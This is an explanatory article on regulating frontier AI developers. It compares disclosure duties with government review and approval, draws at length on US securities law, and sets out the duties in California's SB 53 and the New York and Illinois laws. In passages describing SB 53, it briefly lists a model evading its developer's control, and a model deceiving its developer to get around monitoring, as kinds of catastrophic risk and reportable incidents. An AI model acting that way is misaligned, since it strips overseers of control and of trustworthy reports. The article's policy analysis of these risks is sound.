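# Disclosure duties and direct government review in the regulation of frontier AI

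## What disclosure duties and direct review are

Frontier AI regulation is the law that applies to companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments have two tools for regulating these companies. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or file what it knows about a model, usually with a penalty for lying. In a direct review, a government body tests the model, or examines the evidence about it, and reaches its own view of the danger.

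The United States used both disclosure duties and direct government review in 2026 without settling on either. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit it in *Trust but Verify* (2026) with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The federal government, meanwhile, stopped a release when the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to disable its model Fable 5. Officials had lifted the restriction by July after informal negotiations, Lawfare reported. Congress has not yet chosen an approach. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described proposals in December for transparency rules, mandatory incident reports and continuous independent evaluation, with no clear consensus behind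 any of them. A federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is due to give the president its recommendations by about the start of February 2027. It is considering mandatory incident reporting, among other options, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

### What the developer knows and the official does not

Regulators are at a disadvantage because the developer knows more about its model than any official does. Economists call this information asymmetry, which means that one party has facts the other cannot easily find out. For instance, the developer has the logs of every test it ran, while the official has whatever summary the developer chose to write.

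Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) centre their advice on this asymmetry in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested. Frontier developers, they wrote, hold "the most holistic information" about what their models can do and what could go wrong. As warnings, they cite cigarette makers, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing doubt, and ExxonMobil, whose researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. They also cite a 2024 index in which major AI developers averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about the effects of their models once in use. Those scores are two years old, but one part of the problem has probably grown since. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues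 (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, where outsiders see very little.

The developer's knowledge is also incomplete. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape detection. A duty to disclose can therefore give the government only what the company already knows, unless the law also requires the company to look for such capabilities.

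### The terms

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They say "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether the danger is real. Anthropic, for example, held its Mythos model back from general release in 2026 because of its skill at hacking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier by performance and includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best. American state laws instead apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. An official can check that number without understanding what the model does, though the threshold may miss a model that reaches the same performance with less computation by using better data or algorithms.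 The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has published an argument for regulating large developers as companies, whatever models they train.

A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish specified information or file it with an authority. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses, limitations and risk assessments before deploying it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "disclosure" for information that goes to the public and calls filing with the government "registration". SB 53 also requires incident reports to a state office, so the broader sense of "disclosure" is more useful here.

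Fraud liability is legal responsibility for false or misleading statements, including omissions that make a statement misleading. A developer could face this liability if it announced that a model had passed its biological weapons tests but left out the ones the model failed. Without some liability of this kind, a disclosure duty does little to ensure that disclosures are accurate.

Direct review means that a government body tests a model, or inspects the evidence about it, and reaches its own judgement. For example, government specialists might spend a month trying to make a model break into a mock company network, then write up what happened. Approval is direct review whose outcome decides whether the company may train, use or release the model, much as a drug regulator decides whether a medicine may go on sale. Guha and colleagues call most of this "licensing". People often conflate review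 and approval, but a government laboratory that can only test and report has no approval power.

A third-party audit is a check by a body outside both the developer and the government. An audit firm might read a developer's internal records to see whether the developer ran the tests it had promised. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for more extensive audits, in which auditors rigorously evaluate the developer's practices and verify its safety claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information.

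### Four questions to ask of each tool

Disclosure duties and direct review differ mainly in who produces the evidence, who checks it, who decides on release, and what happens if the evidence is false.

| | Disclosure duty with fraud liability | Direct review without a veto | Approval | Third-party audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence? | The developer | The developer, government testers or both | The developer, often with government tests on top | The developer, with the auditor's own tests |
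| Who checks it? | By default nobody before release; investigators, whistleblowers or plaintiffs afterwards | Government staff | Government staff, before the permitted step | The auditor |
| Who decides on release? | The developer | The developer | The government | The developer, unless a law makes a clean audit a condition |
| What happens if the evidence is false? | A penalty or lawsuit, once somebody finds out | The review may expose it; punishment needs a separate rule | Refusal or loss of permission, plus any penalty | An adverse finding, with legal effects only where a law supplies them |

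The tools differ less in the evidence row than one might expect. An approval agency can base its decision almost entirely on the applicant's own tests, and then it shares a weakness with disclosure, because it sees only what the company looked for. The tools differ more in the release row, where the developer keeps the decision under three of the four arrangements.

### One imaginary release

Suppose a company finishes a new model in March. Its engineers switch off the safeguards and ask the model to attack a copy of a water utility's control software. The model succeeds in three attempts out of ten. With the safeguards back on, it refuses nearly every such request, and the company concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable.

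Under a disclosure duty, the company publishes a report stating the capability, the three-in-ten figure, the safeguards and its conclusion, and releases the model the same day. The official who receives the report doesn't have to know whether three in ten is alarming. In June an engineer comes forward with logs showing that the true figure was seven in ten and that managers knew it when they signed. The state then has a case, which it can make by comparing the report with the logs.

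Under an approval regime, the company hands over the same report in March, along with the logs and access to the model, and waits for a decision. Government testers run their own attacks for six weeks and succeed five times in ten, perhaps because they are more skilled than the engineers or set the test up differently. They would have a good chance of noticing that the reported figure looked low, months before any whistleblower. But they must also decide whether five in ten is too many for a model with these safeguards, which the disclosure official did not have to do. They then grant permission, attach conditions or refuse.

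The tools can also produce different results in other cases. If the company truthfully reports that the model succeeds nine times in ten and that its safeguards barely work, the release is lawful under the disclosure duty, but the approval agency can forbid it. If the company never thinks of testing attacks on water utilities, it can honestly leave them out of its report, and there is little basis for fraud liability unless the law had required that test. Approval helps in this case only if the government's testers are good enough to think of water utilities when the company did not.

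### The case for disclosure first

In its strongest form, the claim is that an official who cannot judge whether a model is safe can still order the company to disclose what it found and punish it for false statements. An official who doesn't understand AI can do almost none of the work of approving models, but can do a fair part of the work of enforcing disclosure with ordinary legal skills and tools.

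Guha and colleagues come closest to this in the scholarly literature. They write that disclosure rules are "forgiving of regulatory unfamiliarity". The company has to collect the information, and the agency can demand everything "relevant" or "material" without understanding in detail how developers build language models, whereas a rule that prescribes conduct needs specific standards from the start. Disclosure also requires less political agreement. In their example, legislators must agree that the harms of facial recognition outweigh its benefits to ban police from using it, but they need only agree that the public has an interest in knowing to make police departments disclose its use.

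Another argument for compulsory disclosure concerns timing. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which a government that acts early may lock in a bad policy and one that waits may leave people exposed. Requiring disclosure lets the government act in the meantime and improves its later choices. Tech Policy Press has published an argument for modeling AI oversight on securities disclosure, which Congress made compulsory after the crash of 1929. The argument is that such disclosure turns a company's private knowledge into facts that outsiders can verify.

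Some of the support for disclosure duties comes from dissatisfaction with direct review. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan and now works at OpenAI, argued in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of frontier AI are too varied for one licensing body, and that such a body would hold too much power over a basic technology. Two months later, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he wrote that the government's interventions in 2026 were effectively licensing, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. OpenAI has an obvious stake in the matter, though Ball says he does not speak for it. He also rejects laissez-faire and wants private bodies to do much of the work of verifying safety claims.

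The claim rests on three premises, and they can fail separately.

One reason to prefer disclosure duties to direct review is that review capacity is scarce. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than one percent of new AI PhD graduates went into public service in 2022. If governments could hire or borrow enough good testers, much of the reason for preferring disclosure would disappear. Disclosure's advantage is also smaller than it looks, because catching false disclosures requires auditors or insiders willing to talk, which also costs money.

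Another premise is that falsehood is easier to establish than danger. This seems right for statements about the record, such as "The model succeeded in three attempts out of ten", which can be checked against the logs. The premise is weakest for the statement the public most wants to rely on, that the remaining risk is acceptable. That statement combines a forecast with a value judgement, and a company can get it badly wrong in good faith. Guha and colleagues note that American securities law protects forward-looking statements that turn out to be mistaken, because predictions are tentative by nature.

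The remaining premise is that somebody acts on what the company discloses. Investors can sell their shares, and analysts advise them on when to do so. Guha and colleagues conclude from research into other industries that disclosure works best when people can understand it, verify it and act on it. The last condition is the hardest to meet for catastrophic risk. A customer can switch to another model, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that individuals cannot opt out of the effects an AI system has on a whole society. Somebody other than the ordinary reader would have to respond, perhaps an insurer, a large business customer, an attorney general or a legislature.

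### The objection that truth does not stop a release

Even a truthful report that a model is dangerous does not keep the model off the market. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) makes this criticism of SB 53, which does not forbid a developer to deploy a model that fails the developer's own safety evaluations. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred the release of models that failed defined safety tests, according to the same paper, but the governor vetoed it.

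*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, applies the point to the stock market. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its draft prospectus, as Reuters described it, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to the article, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that oversees such offerings, can delay a sale of shares but cannot block one on the ground that the business is dangerous. The warnings might protect the company from its own shareholders, but they do nothing for everyone else who bears the risk, so the article calls for Congress to require a licence. A related argument published in Lawfare is that a court examining the matter afterwards comes too late if the harm is irreversible and no payment could make up for it.

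Defenders of disclosure mostly concede much of this. Bommasani and colleagues call transparency necessary but insufficient, and also want independent verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step that should not be the last. Anderljung and colleagues had already listed disclosure as one building block of regulation, alongside safety standards and a way to enforce them, possibly licensing. None of them claims that publication alone would stop a company determined to release a model.

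However, the objection does not fully justify requiring government approval. It is strongest when the company itself has reported that its model failed, and in that case the government needs hardly any expertise to see the problem. A legislature could forbid the release of a model that fails its developer's own published tests, without involving a government laboratory. But that rule would give every developer a reason to write tests its models will pass, and somebody would then have to judge the tests.

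## How securities disclosure works

Some advocates of AI disclosure model their proposals on federal securities law, which requires a company selling shares to the public to give buyers a long list of facts about itself. Congress chose this approach in 1933, when officials in many states were already judging whether shares were fit to be sold.

### Truth or merit

Kansas passed the first well-known "blue-sky" law in 1911, supposedly to stop promoters who would sell shares in the blue sky itself, and most states followed. Many of these laws gave an official the power of merit review, which let him refuse an offering he thought unfair or too risky, even if the seller had described it honestly. Holt's *The Stock Market and the States* reports that the state commissions went after speculative promotions in oil, mining and new industrial ventures. They worried especially about watered stock, meaning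 shares whose face value exceeded the value of the assets behind them.

President Franklin Roosevelt thought the state laws had failed to protect the public, but he did not ask for a federal version of them. Roosevelt (1933), in *Message to Congress on Federal Supervision of Investment Securities*, wrote that the government should do nothing that people might read as "approving or guaranteeing" the soundness of a new security. Instead, the seller would carry "the burden of telling the whole truth." Roosevelt gave reporters the example of a gold mine, which is a gamble even when its promoters act in good faith. The public could still buy shares in one, and would at least know that what the promoters had told them was true. This was a real change, because stock circulars regularly disclaimed, in tiny type, any guarantee of the information in them, as Time reported when the message went to Congress.

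Much of the reasoning came from Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court. Brandeis (1913), in *Other People's Money*, popularised the line that sunlight is "the best of disinfectants". His immediate target was the commissions that investment bankers took for selling shares and bonds. He argued that if every prospectus showed how much of the price went to the banker, investors would refuse overpriced issues and commissions would fall without any official having to set them. His evidence was thin. Investors in London had recently taken only about 10 percent of nine new issues, and a newspaper attributed this to resentment of the middlemen's cut, although money was also tight at the time.

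Brandeis wrote that the law "should not seek to prevent investors from making bad bargains". He also insisted that the facts reach investors, and wanted every circular to state them in large type. He thought filing them only with an official would be about as useful as a food law that let manufacturers send the list of ingredients to a government department and leave it off the label. He believed an earlier British law had largely failed, partly because companies filed their statements only with a public official.

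The Securities Act of 1933 applies this reasoning to the sale of new securities. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extends it to companies whose shares already trade, and it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both laws. Neither Act abolished merit review. The 1933 Act expressly left state securities law in place, so a state could still bar an offering that complied with federal law. In December 1980, Massachusetts regulators barred Apple's first public offering in the state as too risky. Apple's later success doesn't show how the other offerings that states turned away would have done, though people often cite it as proof that merit review is foolish. In 1996 Congress stopped the states from reviewing the merits of securities listed on the national exchanges, but states still review the merits of some smaller offerings.

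### One company goes public

Suppose a company that makes industrial pumps wants to sell shares for the first time, at $20 each. It earns 40 percent of its revenue from a single customer.

The company first files a registration statement with the SEC. Most of it is the prospectus, the document that goes to buyers. The prospectus describes the business, the main risks, the managers and their pay, and how the company will use the money, and it includes several years of accounts that an outside auditor has checked. The company may not complete any sale until the registration statement takes effect.

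SEC staff, who are lawyers and accountants specialising by industry, then read the document. In a first public offering they read it from cover to cover, and virtually every company receives comments, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2021). For the pump maker, the staff might ask when the contract with the large customer ends, or why the accounts record revenue before the pumps leave the factory. They would not ask whether $20 is a fair price. They work almost entirely from paper, and nobody from the SEC counts the pumps in the warehouse. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) states that a review does not guarantee that the disclosure is complete or accurate, and that the company remains responsible for this.

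The company answers each comment in a letter and amends the statement where necessary, sometimes over several rounds. Once it has resolved them all, it asks the SEC to declare the statement effective, and it can start selling when the SEC does so. The staff publish the whole correspondence at least 20 business days after that, so outsiders can see what they questioned. The prospectus must carry a notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares, and it is illegal to tell buyers otherwise. The SEC can block the sale with a stop order if the statement is false or incomplete in an important respect.

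After the offering the pump maker has to keep reporting:

- Once a year it files a Form 10-K, with audited accounts and a full description of the business and its risks.
- It files a shorter Form 10-Q, with unaudited accounts, after each of the other three quarters. President Trump proposed in 2025 that companies report twice a year instead.
- It files a Form 8-K when something important happens between those reports, usually within four business days.

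*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) compares the 8-K to a news bulletin. Some events, such as bankruptcy, always require an 8-K. Others require one only if the company judges them important enough to investors, and since 2023 these have included cyberattacks on the company.

The chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood, that the accounts fairly present the company's condition, and that they have evaluated the internal controls behind the numbers. Signing makes it harder for a chief executive to blame the accounts department if the report proves false. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to twenty if the act was wilful.

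### What happens when the report is wrong

Suppose the prospectus states that the large customer's contract runs for five more years. An employee misread the contract, and the customer can in fact leave on 90 days' notice. When the error becomes public, the shares fall from $20 to $12.

Section 11 of the 1933 Act covers false statements and omissions in a registration statement. A buyer who paid $20 for a share that has fallen to $12 can claim the $8 difference from the company. She doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive her, and normally doesn't have to prove that she read the prospectus. The company's good faith is no defence, but it can reduce the damages by showing that something else caused part of the fall, or defeat the claim by showing that she knew the truth when she bought. Lawyers therefore call the company's liability near-strict.

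Directors, underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) and auditors can also be liable under Section 11, but they have a due-diligence defence if they can show that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. An auditor has to show this only for the accounts it certified, and the directors and banks may rely on those accounts unless they had reason to doubt them. In the pump maker's case, a bank that never asked to see the contract would probably lose. Underwriters send lawyers to read contracts before an offering in large part to avoid losing such a case.

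Opinions get more protection than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement under Section 11 merely because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would expect it to include. For instance, the pump maker may be liable if its managers write that they believe its contracts are lawful but omit that their own lawyers had just told them the opposite.

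Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942 under the 1934 Act, is broader but harder to use. It covers false statements and misleading half-truths in connection with any purchase or sale of securities, including a remark on a conference call. But the plaintiff must prove that the speaker intended to deceive or, in the lower courts' reading, was reckless about the truth. The misread contract would not meet that standard. A plaintiff would have a good case if the customer told the chief executive it was leaving and, a week later, she told analysts it was staying.

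Since 1995, Congress has also required a plaintiff to present facts that strongly suggest this state of mind before she can obtain the company's internal documents. Under *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), private plaintiffs cannot use the rule against a pure omission. If a company leaves out something that SEC rules require it to report, but the omission does not make its other statements misleading, only the SEC can act on it.

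### How important is important?

Both liability rules apply only to material facts. SEC commissioner Sommer (1973), in *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market*, complained that one can answer the question of what investors need to know with "frustrating generality" or "insufferable particularity". The general answer, which the Supreme Court has given, is that they need whatever is material to a decision to buy, sell or hold. The particular answer is a list, found in SEC forms, of items such as sales, cost of goods sold and lease commitments.

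In *TSC v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The Court later applied the same standard to decisions to buy and sell securities.

The standard is hard to apply to an event that may never happen. Basic Inc., a manufacturer, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, although it was in talks with another company. Shareholders who had sold after the denials missed the takeover price and sued. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the parties agree on price and structure. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Court rejected this argument and held that materiality depends on balancing the probability of the event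 against its magnitude.

Suppose the pump maker is now worth $1 billion, with 50 million shares at $20. These are some of the things its managers might be worrying about:

| Possible event | Probability | Loss of company value if it happens | Probability × loss | Share of company value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The large customer leaves (one vague rumour) | 2% | $400 million | $8 million | 0.8% |
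| The large customer leaves (it has asked a rival for bids) | 25% | $400 million | $100 million | 10% |
| The company loses a lawsuit over a faulty valve | 90% | $3 million | $2.7 million | 0.27% |
| An explosion destroys the main factory | 0.5% | $800 million | $4 million | 0.4% |

The customer's departure is very likely material once the customer has asked for bids, since the expected loss is $2 on a $20 share, even though the customer will probably stay. The lawsuit matters little, even though it is nearly certain to end badly. The rumour and the explosion are harder to judge. An investor might well want to know about a one-in-fifty chance of losing 40 percent of her money, even though the expected loss is only 0.8 percent. Expected loss therefore informs the judgement but does not settle it. The Court set no numerical threshold, and SEC staff warned in 1999 against relying only on the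 accountants' rule of thumb that anything under 5 percent is immaterial.

A company does not have to disclose a fact just because it is material. The Court said in *Basic* that silence is not misleading under Rule 10b-5 unless the company has a duty to speak, so Basic could have declined to comment on the talks. The table includes only the investor's loss. If the explosion would also wreck the neighbouring town, that damage would count only through lawsuits, fines, lost sales and other costs to the company.

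### The other readers

SEC staff do only a small part of the work of checking company disclosures, and people with money at stake do most of it. The law requires the SEC to review each reporting company at least once every three years, but the review may cover only the financial statements or a single issue.

Auditors see the company's internal records. They test samples of invoices, confirm bank balances and watch employees count the inventory, but the company pays their fees. Underwriters also see internal documents, though only around the time of an offering, and they want the sale to go ahead. Analysts compare each company report with the previous one and with competitors' reports. Many work for banks that would like the company's business, which can discourage them from advising clients to sell its shares.

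Short sellers have the opposite incentive. They borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back more cheaply, so they profit from finding bad news that other investors have missed. They also profit if a false rumour drives the price down, so their reports need checking too.

Lawyers for private plaintiffs usually work for a share of the recovery, and *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* made it much easier for them to bring class actions. The Supreme Court allowed a presumption that investors in an efficient market rely on the share price, which reflects public statements, so each investor does not have to prove that she knew of the false statement. Critics argue that companies often settle weak cases to avoid the cost of fighting them, and that current shareholders end up paying former ones.

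Insiders know the most about a company's misconduct, but reporting it puts them at the greatest risk. Since 2010 the SEC has had to pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when their original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. An engineer at the pump maker who proves that managers recorded fake sales could earn more from the award than in the rest of her career.

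### Enron

All of these readers had a chance to catch the fraud at Enron, an energy trading company that went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron used partnerships, some run by its finance chief, to keep debt off its books and report profits it had not made. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts, and in 2000 it earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Most analysts were still recommending the shares weeks before the collapse. SEC staff reviewed none of Enron's annual reports after the one for 1997.

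Enron's filings did mention the partnerships, but in footnotes that few readers could follow. The short seller James Chanos began betting against the company in late 2000, about a year before the bankruptcy, after studying its annual report. The disclosures gave one motivated reader enough information to become suspicious, but the auditor and the officials with the power to demand more did not use them in time.

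Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and most of its main provisions address one of these failures. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors, who had largely policed themselves until then. Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Executives must certify the company's reports, and managers must assess its internal controls each year. At larger companies, the auditor must also check that assessment. The Act also created the three-year review rule for SEC staff. Many companies complained about the cost of the controls provision, which is a greater burden for small firms, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from the auditor's check.

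After Enron, Congress kept its basic choice of 1933 to rely on disclosure, and still did not let the SEC judge whether a company's business made sense. It required more verification of those disclosures, so the current system is much more intrusive than one that only requires companies to publish information and penalizes them for lying.

### Did it help investors?

For the first thirty years of compulsory disclosure, almost nobody measured whether it helped investors. *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (Stigler, 1964) compared the large new issues of industrial shares from 1923 to 1928, before the SEC existed, with those from 1949 to 1955. It tracked each share's price relative to the market average for five years. If compulsory disclosure kept bad shares away from the public, or made buyers pay less for them, the later group should have done better.

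The table gives his results for common stock as he first published them. A value of 100 means the new shares exactly kept pace with the market. The standard deviation measures how far individual shares differed from the average.

| Years after issue | 1923–28: average | 1923–28: standard deviation | 1949–55: average | 1949–55: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 43.7 | 81.6 | 23.9 |
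| 2 | 65.1 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 43.7 | 72.6 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 71.9 | 30.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 65.1 | 69.6 | 38.9 |

In both periods, buyers lost almost a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year. The later issues did significantly better only in the third and fourth years, which Stigler attributed mostly to the many companies that had issued shares in 1928, just before the Depression. He concluded that registration had "no important effect" on the quality of new securities. He doubted that the SEC had saved buyers a single dollar, and guessed that registration might cost as much as 5 percent of the value of a new issue.

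Two other economists, Irwin Friend and Edward Herman, corrected errors in the averages and found that the later issues did better in all five years. The securities scholar Seligman (2024) recounts that Stigler then recalculated and found they did better in four of the five, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. Seligman adds that Stigler ignored dividends and did not match the two groups for how strongly their prices respond to the overall market.

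The more interesting dispute is over the standard deviations, which fell by almost half in the first year. Stigler thought the SEC had mainly kept new companies out of the market. Companies less than three years old accounted for 38 of 53 issues in 1923–27 but 6 of 26 in 1949–54. Friend and Herman replied that disclosure ought to have this effect, because investors are less willing to buy a risk they can see, and those who do buy it get fewer surprises. Stigler himself had written in 1961 that the spread of prices in a market is a measure of ignorance. We can't tell from his data who was right, because a depression and a world war separate the two groups, and either could have changed which companies sold shares and who bought them.

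George Benston made a cleaner comparison in 1973. The 1934 Act required companies on the New York Stock Exchange to publish their sales, but about 62 percent of them already did. If the requirement gave investors something valuable, share prices at the companies that had not been publishing sales should have behaved differently from prices at the others when the law was introduced. Benston found no measurable difference. However, his design tests only the effect of publishing sales. The Act's rules against fraud and manipulation applied to both groups, so the comparison would not show any benefit from those rules.

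The best evidence comes from a later extension of the law. Until 1964, companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers rather than on an exchange, were exempt from some or all of the disclosure rules. Congress then extended the rules to those with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders, and the shareholder threshold soon fell to 500. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compares two groups of over-the-counter companies, which the change affected unequally, with exchange-listed companies of similar size and market value relative to book value, for which the law changed nothing. The first group, about 240 companies, had been under none of the four main requirements (registration, regular reports, proxy statements to shareholders, and reports of insiders' holdings and trades)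 and now faced all of them. The second group, 738 companies, already met the requirements for registration and regular reports.

Between January 1963 and November 1965, shares in the companies that faced all four new requirements outperformed those of comparable listed companies by 11.5 to 22.1 percent. Greenstone and colleagues estimated that shareholders gained $3.2 to $6.2 billion in 2005 dollars. Other news about over-the-counter companies could have moved prices over so long a period, so they also looked at the ten weeks around the announcement that each company had complied, which came on different dates for different companies. Prices rose about 3.5 percent more than expected in those weeks, and were roughly flat relative to the comparison group before and after.

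Greenstone and colleagues think share prices rose because shareholders expected managers to waste or take less of the company's money once they had to report on it. They acknowledge that this would benefit investors but not necessarily society, because managers may have lost as much as shareholders gained. Only about two-thirds of the affected companies complied during the period, and those with good news may have been more willing to comply. The amendments also let companies recover insiders' profits from quick trades in the company's shares, so the price gains reflect the combined value of these changes, not of disclosure alone.

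Stigler wrote his 1964 article to attack the SEC study that recommended this extension. Reassessing the dispute in ProMarket, Howell Jackson concluded that the study had proved right about over-the-counter markets, and that Stigler's demand for evidence had changed how financial regulators work. The 1964 results are good evidence that disclosure rules can be worth more to shareholders than they cost. Those results come from ordinary companies whose shareholders could read the reports and then sell their shares or vote against the managers.

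## What frontier AI disclosure laws require

California's SB 53 gives AI developers duties like those of a public company, but far fewer. A developer must publish how it manages severe risks and the results of its assessments, tell the state about certain accidents, and make no false statements about any of this. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois have since copied most of its text.

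### Who must disclose, and about which risks

*California SB 53* (2025), whose enacted text is reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, covers two sizes of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computational operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can pass the threshold by continuing to train a model that started below it. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

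The heavier duties and the fines apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a model above the compute threshold but earned only $300 million must still publish a short report and notify the state of serious incidents, though the Act sets no civil penalty if it fails to.

Nearly everything in the law depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

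- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition is narrow. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a water utility is supervising the model, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition even if it causes a billion dollars in damage. A thousand small frauds would not count either, because no single incident is large enough. The definition also excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

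Unlike securities law, SB 53 is concerned with harm to bystanders, and a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

### What the public can read

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to decide that a capability is dangerous, the safeguards it applies, how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside assessors. They also include how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

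The other public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer only has to give its website, a way to get in touch, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Someone who knows the product could probably write this in an afternoon. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include all this in the system card it would have published anyway.

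SB 53 has no equivalent of the SEC's detailed forms. It does not list the tests a company must run or the units it must use to report results, and it does not require a separate account of the model's capabilities. Readers learn about capabilities only as far as the risk summaries describe them.

Developers may also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, unless the description would give away the secret. Nobody has to approve the redactions in advance. Developers must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later compare it with the published version, but the Act doesn't require them to send it to the state.

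### What only the state receives

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. They must do so every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of incident:

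- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

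Only the last of these can happen without harming anyone or anything. If thieves copy a dangerous model's weights but have not yet used them, the developer has no incident to report under this definition, even though a warning would be most useful then.

Employees are the state's other source of information. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company that it has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, but doesn't have to be right. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large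 developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Unlike the SEC's whistleblower programme, the Act offers no financial reward. Employees outside the protected group must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The public cannot obtain any of these filings through a public records request. From 1 January 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly overview of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employee reports, but both may contain only anonymous, combined information. Brandeis thought a filing that only an official reads was close to useless, but the case for secrecy is better here than it was for bankers' commissions, because a description of how a company monitors its models can help somebody defeat the monitoring. The legislature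 similarly reasoned that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial rewrite of it in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The rewrite brought the law much closer to California's. It adopted the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm guide *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three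 states' laws as sharing one core template.

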